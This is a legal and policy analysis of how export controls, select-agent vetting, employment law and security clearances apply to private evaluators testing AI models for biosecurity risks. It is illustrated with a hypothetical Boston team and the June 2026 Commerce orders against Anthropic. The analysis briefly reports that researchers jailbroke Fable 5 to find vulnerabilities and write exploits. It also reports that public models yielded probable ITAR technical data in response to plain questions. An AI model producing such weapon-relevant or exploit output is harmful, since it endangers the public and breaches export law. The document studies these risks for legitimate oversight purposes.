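The case is harder if the South African typed the prompt, because she sees the answer before any lawyer does and locking the file later cannot undo the release. It is not settled who would be responsible. According to Just Security, the most defensible view is that the company that deploys a closed model and grants access to it is the exporter of its outputs. On that view, the developer exported the method to her, and the evaluator would be the exporter if it forwarded her transcript to another foreign colleague. Civil liability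 for export violations is strict, so an honest mistake would not necessarily protect the developer or the evaluator.

### Technology control plans

Universities, national laboratories and defence companies use technology control plans for mixed teams. These are written rules for keeping controlled information from people not authorised to receive it. Just Security recommends them to AI developers whose foreign employees use powerful internal models. Its version includes logs of all internal use, personnel screening, computer and physical security, staff training and regular audits.

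An evaluator could adapt this fairly easily because it has few people to track. It might sort its prompts before a test and let only US persons run the ones most likely to produce controlled answers. It would keep new transcripts in a restricted folder until someone had classified them, and give foreign colleagues either the cleared parts or a score. On the Boston team, the South African virologist could write and grade questions on unlisted viruses while a colleague ran the Nipah session.

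According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal anything. If an evaluator discovers that a folder had the wrong permissions, a reliable log may show that no foreign employee opened the files. But the log will also contain the hazardous prompts and answers unless the evaluator records only who opened which files.

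A plan does not authorise anyone to receive controlled information. If the only grader fully qualified to judge an answer about Nipah virus is South African, the evaluator must still get a licence or use someone less qualified. Hiring only citizens to avoid this problem may break discrimination law.

### Can a good-faith test break the rules?

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that export controls can apply to an evaluation even when American companies run it entirely inside the United States. Many of the best biosecurity specialists are foreign nationals, and a single evaluation may involve several of them at the developer and at outside evaluators. Each exchange of prompts, transcripts or draft findings with them is a possible export. If the evaluation exposes a weakness, fixing it can involve further exchanges.

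Bloomfield and colleagues note that a first export licence can take a month or more, while developers want evaluations finished within weeks. The gap can be even wider in practice, since some tests last only a few days. The developer then has to delay its release, restrict the test to US persons and lose expertise, or risk breaking the law. Bloomfield and colleagues also worry that some firms will test less.

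The argument is strongest for the ITAR. It is weaker for the EAR than the paper's examples suggest, because many of the foreign experts in those examples come from Canada, Britain and the European Union, which belong to the Australia Group. The evaluator would often need no Commerce licence for these experts, so the EAR mainly obstruct experts from elsewhere.

Both agencies can also issue authorisations that last several years and allow repeated transfers to named foreign parties. An evaluator with a stable team could obtain these before any developer requests a test. That would avoid much of the delay, but it would not help with a specialist hired for one test. The evaluator would also have to describe the information in advance, which is awkward when the purpose of the test is to find out what the model will produce.

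The paper cites no evaluator that either agency has penalised. Its evidence that the problem affects real work comes from OpenAI. In a submission to the White House on 27 October 2025, the company called export controls one of the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for general authorisations that would let AI companies test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without individual licences. The covering letter (Lehane, 2025) gave priority to electricity supply, so export rules were not the submission's main subject. OpenAI would also benefit from lighter rules. Still, a large developer with its own lawyers considered the obstacle serious enough to raise, and a small nonprofit would presumably find it harder to manage.

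### Helping to design a weapon

A separate part of the EAR bars US persons from supporting the development, production or use of biological weapons. "Support" includes any service they know may assist or benefit such work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in an analysis from the GPT-4 period that this applies even when all the underlying material is published or foreign. The exclusions for public information therefore do not exempt such support. For this purpose, anyone physically in the United States is a US person, so the British and South African members of the Boston team would have to obey the rule too.

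Bloomfield and colleagues think a tester does not violate export controls by persuading a model to describe how to modify a pathogen for use as a weapon. They are surely right about the ordinary case, in which the tester is measuring a model and knows of no weapon that the work would assist. CSET also says that export controls do not cover activity that takes place wholly inside the United States and involves no foreign person.

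The definition of knowledge still leaves some room for worry. CSET explains, in discussing the related controls on exports for weapons use, that knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and that people cannot avoid liability by deliberately ignoring the facts. An evaluator that noticed something odd about a request from an unfamiliar foreign organisation and still sent it detailed results could face legal trouble, while one that grades transcripts in its own office should not. Without official guidance, some researchers may avoid both activities because the penalties include prison.

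### The proposed guidance and safe harbour

Bloomfield and colleagues want the agencies to begin by issuing guidance that confirms that genuine biosecurity evaluations serve US national security, explains which licences suit them, guarantees response times, and states that such tests need no licence under the rule on US persons' activities. This seems easy to justify, because it would cost little and remove the least plausible of the legal threats.

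They also propose a safe harbour, with a new licence exception under the EAR and a matching exemption under the ITAR. Approved organisations could then run essential tests with foreign specialists without applying for a licence each time. To prevent abuse, the agencies might limit the safe harbour to people from low-risk countries and require biosecurity protocols, staff screening, records that the government can inspect, and periodic audits. Chemical, radiological and nuclear tests would get similar treatment, because developers usually run them alongside biological ones.

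Under the nationality limit, the British member of the Boston team would gain the most, because the EAR already seldom restrict her and the exemption would remove the ITAR barrier. The South African member might gain nothing if the agencies defined low risk by Australia Group membership. The other conditions would favour larger evaluators, which can afford audits and formal screening. That may be an acceptable drawback, because an exemption for military biological data would be dangerous if almost any group could claim it.

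### A reason to test more

Export law also gives developers a reason to evaluate their models. If a public model gives controlled information to a foreign user, the developer may have exported that information. Bloomfield and colleagues think this should make companies more eager to find out what their models can produce, provided the law does not obstruct the testing.

The Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel work, tested whether publicly available models from four leading American developers produce such information. It covered several categories of the Munitions List and had help from an expert who had done this kind of classification for the State Department. According to Just Security, every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category. The testers asked plain questions and did not use jailbreaks (techniques for getting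 around a model's safeguards).

This shows that the problem is more than theoretical, but the test was limited. The institute presents it as a proof of concept and did not measure how often models produce controlled information. The items were not designed to check whether the answers were right, and a convincing but faulty design may be of little use to a weapon maker. The institute kept the categories secret to avoid helping people get around the rules, so outsiders cannot repeat the test or tell whether it included biological agents. The organisation that ran the test is also campaigning for new rules, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

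Export controls still put private evaluators in an awkward position. A developer that takes its export duties seriously will want outside evaluators to look for controlled outputs. When the evaluators find some, they will have controlled material on their own computers and the same duty as the developer to keep it from colleagues who are not authorized to receive it.

### The June 2026 orders

Until 2026, this argument was mostly about information a model might produce. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict access to the models themselves.

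On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes them as the same underlying model, with certain safeguards lifted in Mythos 5. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to give either model to any destination worldwide or to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

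The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell one company, without a public rule, that it needs a licence for transactions that would otherwise need none. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by lawyers at Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone.

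The dispute was about cyberattacks. Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities and write code that exploited them. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described the result as close to a working cyberweapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. In the letter, Lutnick expressed the fear that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

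Commerce relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter that allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations, and to the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick withdrew the June controls on both models four days later.

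As conditions of the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for model releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Lawyers at Spencer Fane complained that the letter set no criteria for doing so and provided no hearing or appeal. They had represented a company that sued over the order, so they were not neutral, but their description of the letter seems fair.

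### Was access an export?

The main legal objection is that someone who uses a model over the internet receives its answers but not its weights, which stay on the developer's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 concluding that remote use of cloud software was not an export, provided no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

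Commerce could answer that access to a model is different, because a rival who asks a model enough questions can train a copy on its answers, a practice called distillation. This argument is unconvincing, according to Harvard Law Review's essay, because the EAR do not treat the release of object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it.

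Rozenshtein thought the order had at least a plausible legal framework. The weights fit the definition of technology well, and dangerous answers might fit it too if someone needs them to develop or use a controlled item. Neither theory easily supports an order against all foreign use. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, and a control on dangerous answers would not cover harmless ones. To justify the wider ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

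The choice of legal provisions raised further doubt. One concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, yet the letter covered Canadians and Britons as well as Chinese and Russian nationals. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Two Democrats and two Republicans asked in a separate letter of 18 June whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that the statute requires before such a control (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

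On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims, so the case did not settle whether access to a model is an export. Kessler told Congress that BIS still had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

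### The same order against a biological evaluator

Commerce might have a better legal basis for a similar letter about a model's biological abilities than it had in June. CSET describes a long-standing part of the EAR that requires a licence for any item, listed or not, if the exporter knows it will help someone make biological weapons. BIS can also inform a company that a particular transaction carries that risk. The objection that access is not an export would remain, and an evaluator could fairly say that testing a model is not making a weapon, though it might already have lost access by then.

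Such an order would restrict the Boston team much more broadly than the ordinary rules do. The British virologist may normally see the Nipah method without a licence. Under an order like that of 12 June, neither she nor her South African colleague could use the model at all, even to ask about harmless yeast. Greenberg Traurig also warned companies to check indirect access, including internal tools that pass requests to a restricted model. An evaluator would have to check its automated test scripts, because a foreign employee who starts one is arguably using the model.

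A small evaluator knows the nationality of its staff, so the two US persons could legally continue working. In June they still could not have used the models, because Anthropic had switched them off for everyone. The models were unavailable for 18 days, while SecureBio usually gets only a few days for a test. An evaluator based in London would be a foreign organisation, so it would need a licence for its entire team.

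The partial reprieve of 26 June would also have excluded many evaluators. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure, which does not seem to cover biosecurity nonprofits. The reprieve exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees, but as worded it would have excluded foreign evaluators who worked in Anthropic's office for another employer, unless that employer was on the approved list.

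Rozenshtein worried that a control on weights could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault that had alarmed the government. The same could happen in biology. If an evaluator reported that a model gave workable advice on a dangerous virus and Commerce responded with an order like June's, the evaluator's foreign virologists could not check whether the developer's fix worked. A developer that expected this might become less willing to let outsiders look for such faults.

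## Personnel reliability programs and what a private employer can copy

Export rules sort an evaluator's staff by nationality, which is a poor predictor of who would steal an answer key. Laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens face the same insider risk, and the US government requires them to address it. The FBI checks everyone who has access to a select agent. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also assess each person's suitability and keep reassessing it. The Defense Department adds a personnel reliability program, which combines initial screening with continuing observation.

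None of this applies to an evaluator that works only on computers. Such an evaluator can copy much of it voluntarily, but it cannot search the FBI's files, and employment law restricts some of what the military does routinely.

### The FBI security risk assessment

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), a laboratory may not give anyone access to a select agent until the government has approved that person. Access includes the ability to gain possession, so the rule covers a technician who has a key to the freezer but never opens it.

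According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* on these checks, the laboratory's Responsible Official, who answers to the government for its compliance, first requests approval for a named worker. The worker fills in a form and returns it to the official. The program's *Security Risk Assessments* says the official then reviews and signs the form, and the laboratory sends it to the FBI with the worker's fingerprint cards. FBI analysts search their databases and report to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture, which makes the decision.

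The search goes well beyond a commercial background check. The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) lists criminal, court and immigration records, the no-fly list, firearm restrictions, military and veterans' mental health records, Canadian police data and the FBI's own classified databases. The analysts are looking for facts that make someone a "restricted person" under section 175b of the federal criminal code. The law bars:

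- anyone under indictment for, or convicted of, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- fugitives from justice
- unlawful users of controlled drugs
- foreigners who are in the United States unlawfully
- people whom an authority has formally found mentally unfit or committed to a mental institution
- nationals of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are US permanent residents, and anyone who acts for such a government
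- people with a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces
- members and agents of terrorist organisations

The government may also refuse anyone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of committing a terrorist crime, knowingly being involved with a violent organisation, or being a foreign agent. Some of the check's criteria exclude people who pose no obvious danger. The FBI warns that someone who has used marijuana in the past year can fail even in a state where the drug is legal.

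Approval lasts for up to three years. During that time, the FBI receives an automatic notice if police arrest an approved person. Someone who loses access can appeal in writing within 180 days but remains barred while the appeal is pending.

These rules restrict foreigners less than export law does. The British and South African members of the Boston team could qualify for access to a select agent if they had valid visas and applied from inside the United States.

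By July 2024, the FBI had completed 88,536 assessments and restricted 500 people, about one for every 177 assessments. The low rate is unsurprising, because a laboratory is unlikely to nominate a fugitive. Because almost everyone passes, approval reveals little about a person's intentions. The check finds only people whose past or legal status already appears in a record, so someone planning a first theft will pass.

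### Suitability checks for the most dangerous agents

CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2012) implemented an executive order by creating "Tier 1" for the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or other devastating effects. Tier 1 now includes the Ebola, Nipah and smallpox viruses and the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. A laboratory that holds any Tier 1 agent must assess people before giving them access and monitor them afterwards.

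The rules leave most of the method to the laboratory. Its security plan must include a way for staff to report incidents or conditions, their own or a colleague's, that could affect someone's ability to work safely or protect the agents from theft. The laboratory must also train staff in how to report. People with unescorted access to smallpox virus also need a Top Secret clearance.

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* recommends judging the "whole person". A laboratory can check past addresses, jobs, degrees, professional licences, criminal records and visa status. It can ask referees whether the applicant is honest and stable, has conflicting allegiances or might be open to coercion. For supervisors, it may also look at past complaints and staff turnover. An old offence need not count against an applicant. The guidance counts a willingness to disclose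 it in the applicant's favour and an attempt to hide it against them.

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* suggests annual performance reviews for people who already have access, along with repeat checks of their criminal records and visas and a periodic review of whether each person still needs access. That last check costs almost nothing and does not require anyone to predict behaviour.

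According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* on suitability, the regulations do not require drug tests, credit reports or medication monitoring, but a laboratory that uses them must obey federal, state and local law. The program also says that the official who certifies staff should ideally come from outside their chain of command. It accepts a background investigation for a security clearance as a useful supplement to the laboratory's own assessment, but not as a replacement.

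### The Defense Department's program

The military applies stricter rules to its own laboratories. The Department of Defense's *Security Standards for Safeguarding Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2020) requires anyone with unescorted access to Tier 1 agents to join its biological personnel reliability program. People who can enter the rooms alone must join even if they cannot reach the agents. The Navy Bureau of Medicine and Surgery's *Security Standards and Processes for Safeguarding Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2026) still requires the program in naval medical laboratories and extends its rules to contractors who need access there.

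A certifying official begins by interviewing the candidate, who must already be eligible for a Secret clearance. A medical authority evaluates the candidate's physical competence and mental stability, and the candidate takes a drug test. The official reviews personnel records and confirms with the supervisor that the candidate has the skills for the job. After a final interview, a successful candidate signs an agreement to follow the program's requirements. The certifying official and the laboratory's Responsible Official must both agree before the candidate gets access.

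Observation continues for as long as the person stays in the program. Members must report any medical evaluation, treatment or medication to the medical authority, and report problems in themselves and in colleagues. They also face random drug tests and periodic reinvestigation. Failing to report a relevant problem is grounds for removal.

The program distinguishes between a temporary difficulty and a loss of trust. Someone with a short-term condition that affects their work goes on restriction, which is not a judgment on their reliability. If the official learns of something that might justify termination, such as a positive drug test, the person must stop work immediately. The official then has 15 working days to give written reasons, and the person has 10 working days to reply. Someone removed from the program can later apply to return with evidence that the cause no longer exists.

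There is also some protection for privacy. If a sexual assault victim wants the assault kept confidential, the medical authority can tell the certifying official, who decides on access, that something affects the person's fitness for duty without revealing what happened. This arrangement is worth copying wherever an employer handles sensitive personal information, because people are more likely to come forward if their manager will not learn everything.

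### What the Ivins case showed

In the autumn of 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID) in Maryland. He had authorised access to anthrax as part of his job. Ivins died of an apparently intentional overdose in 2008 after learning that prosecutors planned to indict him, so no jury heard the evidence. The Department of Justice published its case in the *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010).

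At the Justice Department's request, a federal judge authorised the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, made up mostly of psychiatrists, to study Ivins's sealed medical records. The panel reported in March 2011. According to CBS News' *Panel*, it found that Ivins had a long history of diagnosable mental illness when he joined the institute in 1980, which would have disqualified him from a Secret clearance if anyone had known. He had left this history off his medical forms but had named a former psychiatrist on his disclosure forms. Background investigators neither interviewed her nor read her records.

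His employer missed chances too. Willman recounts in *The Mirage Man* that in 2000, a psychiatrist who had once treated Ivins called him the "scariest" patient he had ever had. An Army official told Willman that the institute had never evaluated Ivins for mental fitness. The New York Sun's *Despite Demons, Ivins Stayed At High-Security Lab* reported that one colleague remembered him weeping openly at his desk. The Christian Science Monitor's *How did anthrax suspect Ivins keep security clearance?* reported that he lost his access on 1 November 2007, six years after the attacks.

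The FBI's case against Ivins remains disputed. A National Research Council committee reviewed the science, and its chair, Alice P. Gast, reported in her *Opening Statement* that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The spores were consistent with those in a flask Ivins kept, but the link was not definitive. No forensic evidence clearly shows that he posted the letters. An article in The Hospitalist argued that the behavioural panel went against the ethics of forensic psychiatry by treating his psychological profile as evidence of guilt. Investigators had also pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, for years before clearing him.

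Even if Ivins was innocent, the vetting failed by its own standards, because investigators did not follow up a lead he gave them. That failure would have been easy to fix. It is harder to say how much peer reporting would have helped. Some of his colleagues noticed that he was in distress, but others defended his innocence after his death. In the Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree*, the panel's chairman, Gregory Saathoff, said they were loyal because Ivins had hidden his obsessions from the people closest to him.

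The FBI check would probably not have stopped Ivins either. He presumably passed it, since he kept his access for five years after Congress made it law in 2002. Psychiatric treatment does not make someone a restricted person unless an authority has committed them or formally found them unfit. The panel did not offer a better filter, and according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), none of the panel's members believed that a "bioterrorist profile" exists.

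Weak security around the spores made the screening failure worse. PBS's *Secret Reports* described a review by Sandia National Laboratories that found Fort Detrick's personnel database omitted 213 of the institute's employees and still included 80 people who no longer worked there. Someone had also left a tube of Ivins's spores in a refrigerator in another building for weeks. An organisation needs an accurate list of who has access before it tries to judge anyone's character.

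### The 2009 advice against a national program

After Ivins's death, the government considered requiring every select agent laboratory to run a reliability program like the military's. In 2009, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal board, advised against it. The board found too little evidence that such programs reduce the insider threat to justify the burden on research. It preferred to strengthen existing practices and encourage a culture in which scientists take responsibility for one another's conduct.

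A National Research Council committee reached similar conclusions that year. It wanted to keep the FBI check but let people appeal based on the circumstances of a disqualifying fact as well as the accuracy of the record. It also recommended grading the select agents by risk, training staff in ethics, and building trust so that people would raise concerns. It thought laboratories should control access to the stocks rather than count vials, because a thief can take a tiny sample and grow more. This advice applies even more to digital files, since a thief can copy an answer key and leave the original in place.

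The 2012 rule was a compromise. It required suitability assessments and monitoring, which the advisory board had been reluctant to impose nationally, but only for Tier 1 agents and with few fixed methods. The two advisory bodies had found that nobody could show that reliability programs work, though they had not shown that the programs fail. This lack of evidence is a reason to be cautious about expensive screening, but not to drop a cheap reference check.

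### Why screening produces so many false alarms

Malicious insiders are rare, which limits what any screening test can achieve. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 applicants is malicious, and that a test flags 80% of malicious applicants (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of harmless ones (its specificity). Both figures would be impressive for a test of human intentions.

| Out of 10,000 applicants (invented figures) | Flagged | Passed |
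|---|---|---|
| 1 malicious person | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 9,999 harmless people | about 500 | about 9,499 |

The chance that a flagged person is malicious is the number of true alarms divided by all alarms:

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 500) ≈ 0.0016, or about 0.16%

An employer that rejected everyone the test flagged would turn away more than 600 harmless people for each malicious one. For most of the people it flagged to be malicious, the test would need a specificity above 99.99%.

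At an evaluator with 20 employees, this test would flag one harmless person on average, and it would catch a real threat at only one in every 625 such organisations. The rate of malice among evaluators' staff is unknown and may be higher than one in 10,000, because a hostile state might try to place or recruit someone there. Even at one in 100, about six out of seven flags would be false.

The FBI's analysts restricted people in only about 0.6% of assessments, so at most about 0.6% of the results were false alarms, compared with 5% in the example. The rate is low because the FBI looks for recorded facts, such as a conviction, rather than trying to predict behaviour. Nobody knows how many dangerous people passed, so nobody can calculate the check's sensitivity, which is the share of dangerous people it catches.

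The arithmetic leaves out deterrence. Someone with a forged degree may not apply to an evaluator that phones universities, and that benefit doesn't show up in a count of rejected applicants. The arithmetic also treats a flag as a rejection. A false alarm does much less harm if it leads only to a further question and the employer is willing to accept a good answer.

### Monitoring and two-person rules

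Monitoring also produces false alarms, but they concern conduct rather than character, so the employee has a specific event to explain, unlike an applicant whom an interviewer merely found odd. If a log shows that an employee downloaded an entire test set the night before resigning, the evaluator can ask why, and the employee may have an innocent explanation, such as making a backup.

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in a sensitive action, so it can stop a malicious employee whom no one has identified. At the invented rate of one malicious person in 10,000, the chance that two randomly chosen people are both malicious is one in 100 million, if their intentions are unrelated. The real protection is weaker, because one person might recruit or deceive the other, and a busy colleague might approve a request without reading it.

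For an evaluator, the rule works best on a few actions that would be hard to reverse, such as sending out a hazardous test set, creating an API key for a model without safeguards, or switching off logging. It cannot stop someone from memorising an answer they need for their work. It would also add a lot of staff time to open-ended testing. Pairing the biologists throughout SecureBio's long conversations with GPT-5.5, for example, could have doubled the staff time. Having a colleague read a sample of the transcripts afterwards would take less time, but it would only detect a leak after it had happened.

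The evidence therefore favours modest screening at the start, with most of the effort going into access limits and monitoring. Screening can confirm someone's identity and establish that they have not lied about their past, but it predicts poorly what they will do three years later, when they may be in debt or angry with their employer.

### What an evaluator can do alone

Most of the Tier 1 guidance describes hiring checks that an employer could make without special authority. An evaluator can inspect identity documents, confirm degrees with the registrar and speak to former employers using contact details it found independently. With the applicant's permission, it can pay a screening company to search criminal records. Unexplained gaps and false claims deserve a follow-up, given what investigators missed in Ivins's case.

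A private evaluator can also ask employees about conflicts of interest. An employee might own shares in an AI developer, advise a company that sells DNA, or have an undisclosed contract with a foreign institution. Many such ties are harmless once the evaluator knows about them, because it can move the person to a different test or keep them away from one set of files.

Continuing review can be simple in a small organisation. Once a year, a manager could ask whether each person still needs every folder and model login they have, whether their outside interests have changed, and whether anything is making the work difficult. Staff should know in advance what they have to report about themselves and their colleagues. They would be more likely to report honestly if an admission led to a temporary restriction without penalty, like the military's, than if any admission could end their career.

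A small evaluator may also struggle to find an independent certifying official, because on a team of four, everyone may work closely with the person under review. A board member or an outside human resources adviser could decide disputed cases. The evaluator could also adopt the military's practice of giving the person written reasons and time to reply, which takes little effort and makes a personal grudge easier to spot.

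When someone leaves, the evaluator should remove their access the same day. The select agent program tells laboratories to recover keys and disable passwords when a person loses access. It also recommends reviewing the inventory and access records, depending on the person's role and whether there was any suspicious activity. An evaluator would disable the person's model logins and replace any shared API keys, and could then check what the person had recently downloaded.

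A private evaluator that holds only files cannot use the FBI's part of the process. An application for a security risk assessment has to come through a laboratory that is registering or has registered for select agents, and such an evaluator has nothing to register. Hiring someone who already has approval does not help, because approval can move only between registered organisations. A private employer also has no general right to search the FBI's criminal files, let alone its terrorism or intelligence holdings. A commercial check relies mainly on court and other public records, so it may find little about a person who grew up abroad.

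Congress could change this. It already provides for FBI fingerprint checks on people with unescorted access to private nuclear power plants, and the FBI also sends arrest notices to authorised agencies that oversee schoolteachers and daycare workers. A similar law for evaluators would have to define who counts as one, or any company could call itself an evaluator and check its employees' criminal records. It would also do little to stop malicious people who have no record.

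### The limits set by employment law

An evaluator that buys a background report from a screening company must follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers criminal and employment histories as well as credit. It must tell the applicant in a separate document that it will obtain a report, and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it must provide a copy and a summary of the person's rights, so that the applicant can correct mistakes. If it then rejects the applicant, it must send a final notice. These steps take time, so an evaluator that recruits a specialist for a five-day test should begin the check before the developer grants access.

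A blanket ban on hiring anyone with a conviction can amount to racial discrimination under federal law if it excludes some groups disproportionately and has no good connection to the job. Employers can reduce this legal risk by considering the offence, how long ago it happened and the duties of the post, as the select agent guidance also advises. But the guidance also suggests that repeated arrests without a conviction may point to instability. A private employer should be wary of copying that, because Massachusetts, where the Boston team works, generally forbids employers to ask about arrests that did not lead to a conviction.

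Disability law prevents private employers from copying much of the military's medical review. The Americans with Disabilities Act applies to employers with at least 15 staff, and many states set a lower threshold. Before making a job offer, an employer may not ask about an applicant's health or psychiatric history. After a conditional offer, it may require a medical examination if everyone entering the same kind of job has one. It may then withdraw the offer on medical grounds only for reasons that are job-related and necessary to the business. Once a person has started work, medical questions need a similar justification.

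An evaluator that told its whole staff to report every treatment and medication, as the military does, would probably break the law. It would also be unwise, because most people with a psychiatric history are no danger to anyone, and a rule that punished people for getting treatment would encourage them to avoid it. The evaluator can still suspend an employee's access for behaviour, such as threatening a colleague or repeatedly ignoring the rules for handling files, without asking for a diagnosis.

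The Americans with Disabilities Act does not treat a test for illegal drugs as a medical examination, but state laws on drug testing and marijuana vary widely. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars most private employers from using lie detectors.

Export rules seldom justify hiring only US citizens. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids employers with four or more staff from preferring citizens over other protected workers, including refugees and many permanent residents, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Both sets of export rules treat permanent residents and refugees as US persons, so avoiding licences does not justify advertising a job for citizens only. In 2023, General Motors settled a Justice Department claim that it had demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents while checking their export status.

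The British and South African members of the Boston team have less protection because they are on temporary visas. The evaluator could probably decline to hire the South African virologist for a post that required an export licence it did not want to seek, but rejecting her because it distrusted South Africans would be national-origin discrimination. The safest course is to choose the best candidate first, then address separately what that person may legally see.

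In Britain, an employer can ask any applicant for a basic criminal record certificate, which shows only unspent convictions. The law reserves fuller certificates for listed roles, mostly those involving children, vulnerable adults or certain positions of trust. Police can require a laboratory with listed pathogens to name the people who have access to them, and the Home Secretary can order it to exclude someone on security grounds. As in the United States, these powers apply to physical material, so a private evaluator in London that holds only files would have to rely on the basic certificate and its own checks.

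### What evaluators disclose

Private evaluators appear to publish little about how they vet their staff. The most detailed public account of vetting for work with unfiltered models is Anthropic's admission of weak screening by its vendors, and it covers contractors rather than evaluators. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether a particular evaluator screens its staff better than those vendors.

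An evaluator could at least disclose whether it checks criminal records and references, how often it reviews access, and who decides disputed cases. A developer could use this information to decide whether to hand over a model without safeguards, and it would not help a malicious applicant much. An evaluator might reasonably fear that a detailed description of its vetting would help an infiltrator prepare, but the government publishes the grounds on which it bars people from access to select agents, and the FBI has released a list of the databases it searches.

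## Security clearances and classified evaluations

A security clearance would give an evaluator a government background check on its staff, which it cannot buy. It could also let those staff read intelligence about attempts to make biological weapons. But an evaluator cannot simply apply for a clearance, because the US government clears people and companies only for work that requires classified information, and testing a model for its developer normally doesn't.

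### Clearing a person

An agency or an employer with a facility clearance has to nominate the candidate for a job that requires access to classified information. The candidate then fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) investigates most contractors' staff. For a Secret clearance, it relies mainly on records. For Top Secret, its investigators also interview the candidate and people who know them.

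A trained official, the adjudicator, weighs the results against 13 guidelines that the Director of National Intelligence signed in December 2016 and that took effect in June 2017. The guidelines include foreign influence, money problems, drug misuse, psychological conditions, outside activities and past handling of protected information. The adjudicator decides most cases on more than one fact and considers mitigating circumstances, such as a debt that the candidate is paying off. Foreign influence may be the most awkward guideline for virologists, many of whom have co-authors, relatives or paid visiting posts abroad.

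Successful candidates sign a lifelong non-disclosure agreement, and automated checks then look for new arrests or financial trouble. A clearance alone doesn't give someone access to a classified document. Whoever holds the document must first decide that the person has a "need-to-know", meaning that they require it for an authorised task. A cleared virologist who grades a model's answers about anthrax might therefore never see the intelligence that prompted the questions.

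In 2004 Congress set a target of completing the fastest 90% of clearance cases in an average of 60 days. DCSA's figures from late 2024 and early 2025 show that those cases took around eight months for Top Secret and between four and five months for Secret. Someone whose questionnaire raises no concerns may get an interim clearance much sooner. The government pays for contractors' investigations, so the wait matters more than the price. In recent years DCSA has charged its government customers between $5,000 and $6,000 for a Top Secret investigation and a few hundred dollars for a Secret one.

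Clearance rules are stricter than export law because only US citizens can hold a clearance. The permanent resident on the Boston team counts as a US person under export law and may therefore see the Nipah and anthrax methods, but could not be cleared. In rare cases the government gives a non-citizen a limited access authorisation, up to Secret, for a specific contract. The person must have unusual skills that the work urgently needs, there must be no suitable American available, and the information must be of a kind the government would release to the person's home country. The British virologist might conceivably qualify, but her South African colleague would be much less likely to.

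### Clearing a company

A company needs a facility clearance under 32 CFR Part 117, the federal industrial security regulation, before its staff can work on a classified contract. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company and show that a particular contract, or one under negotiation, requires access to classified information. The company must be organised under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of integrity. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of insider threats all need personal clearances, so a nonprofit with a British director would have to reorganise before it could begin classified work.

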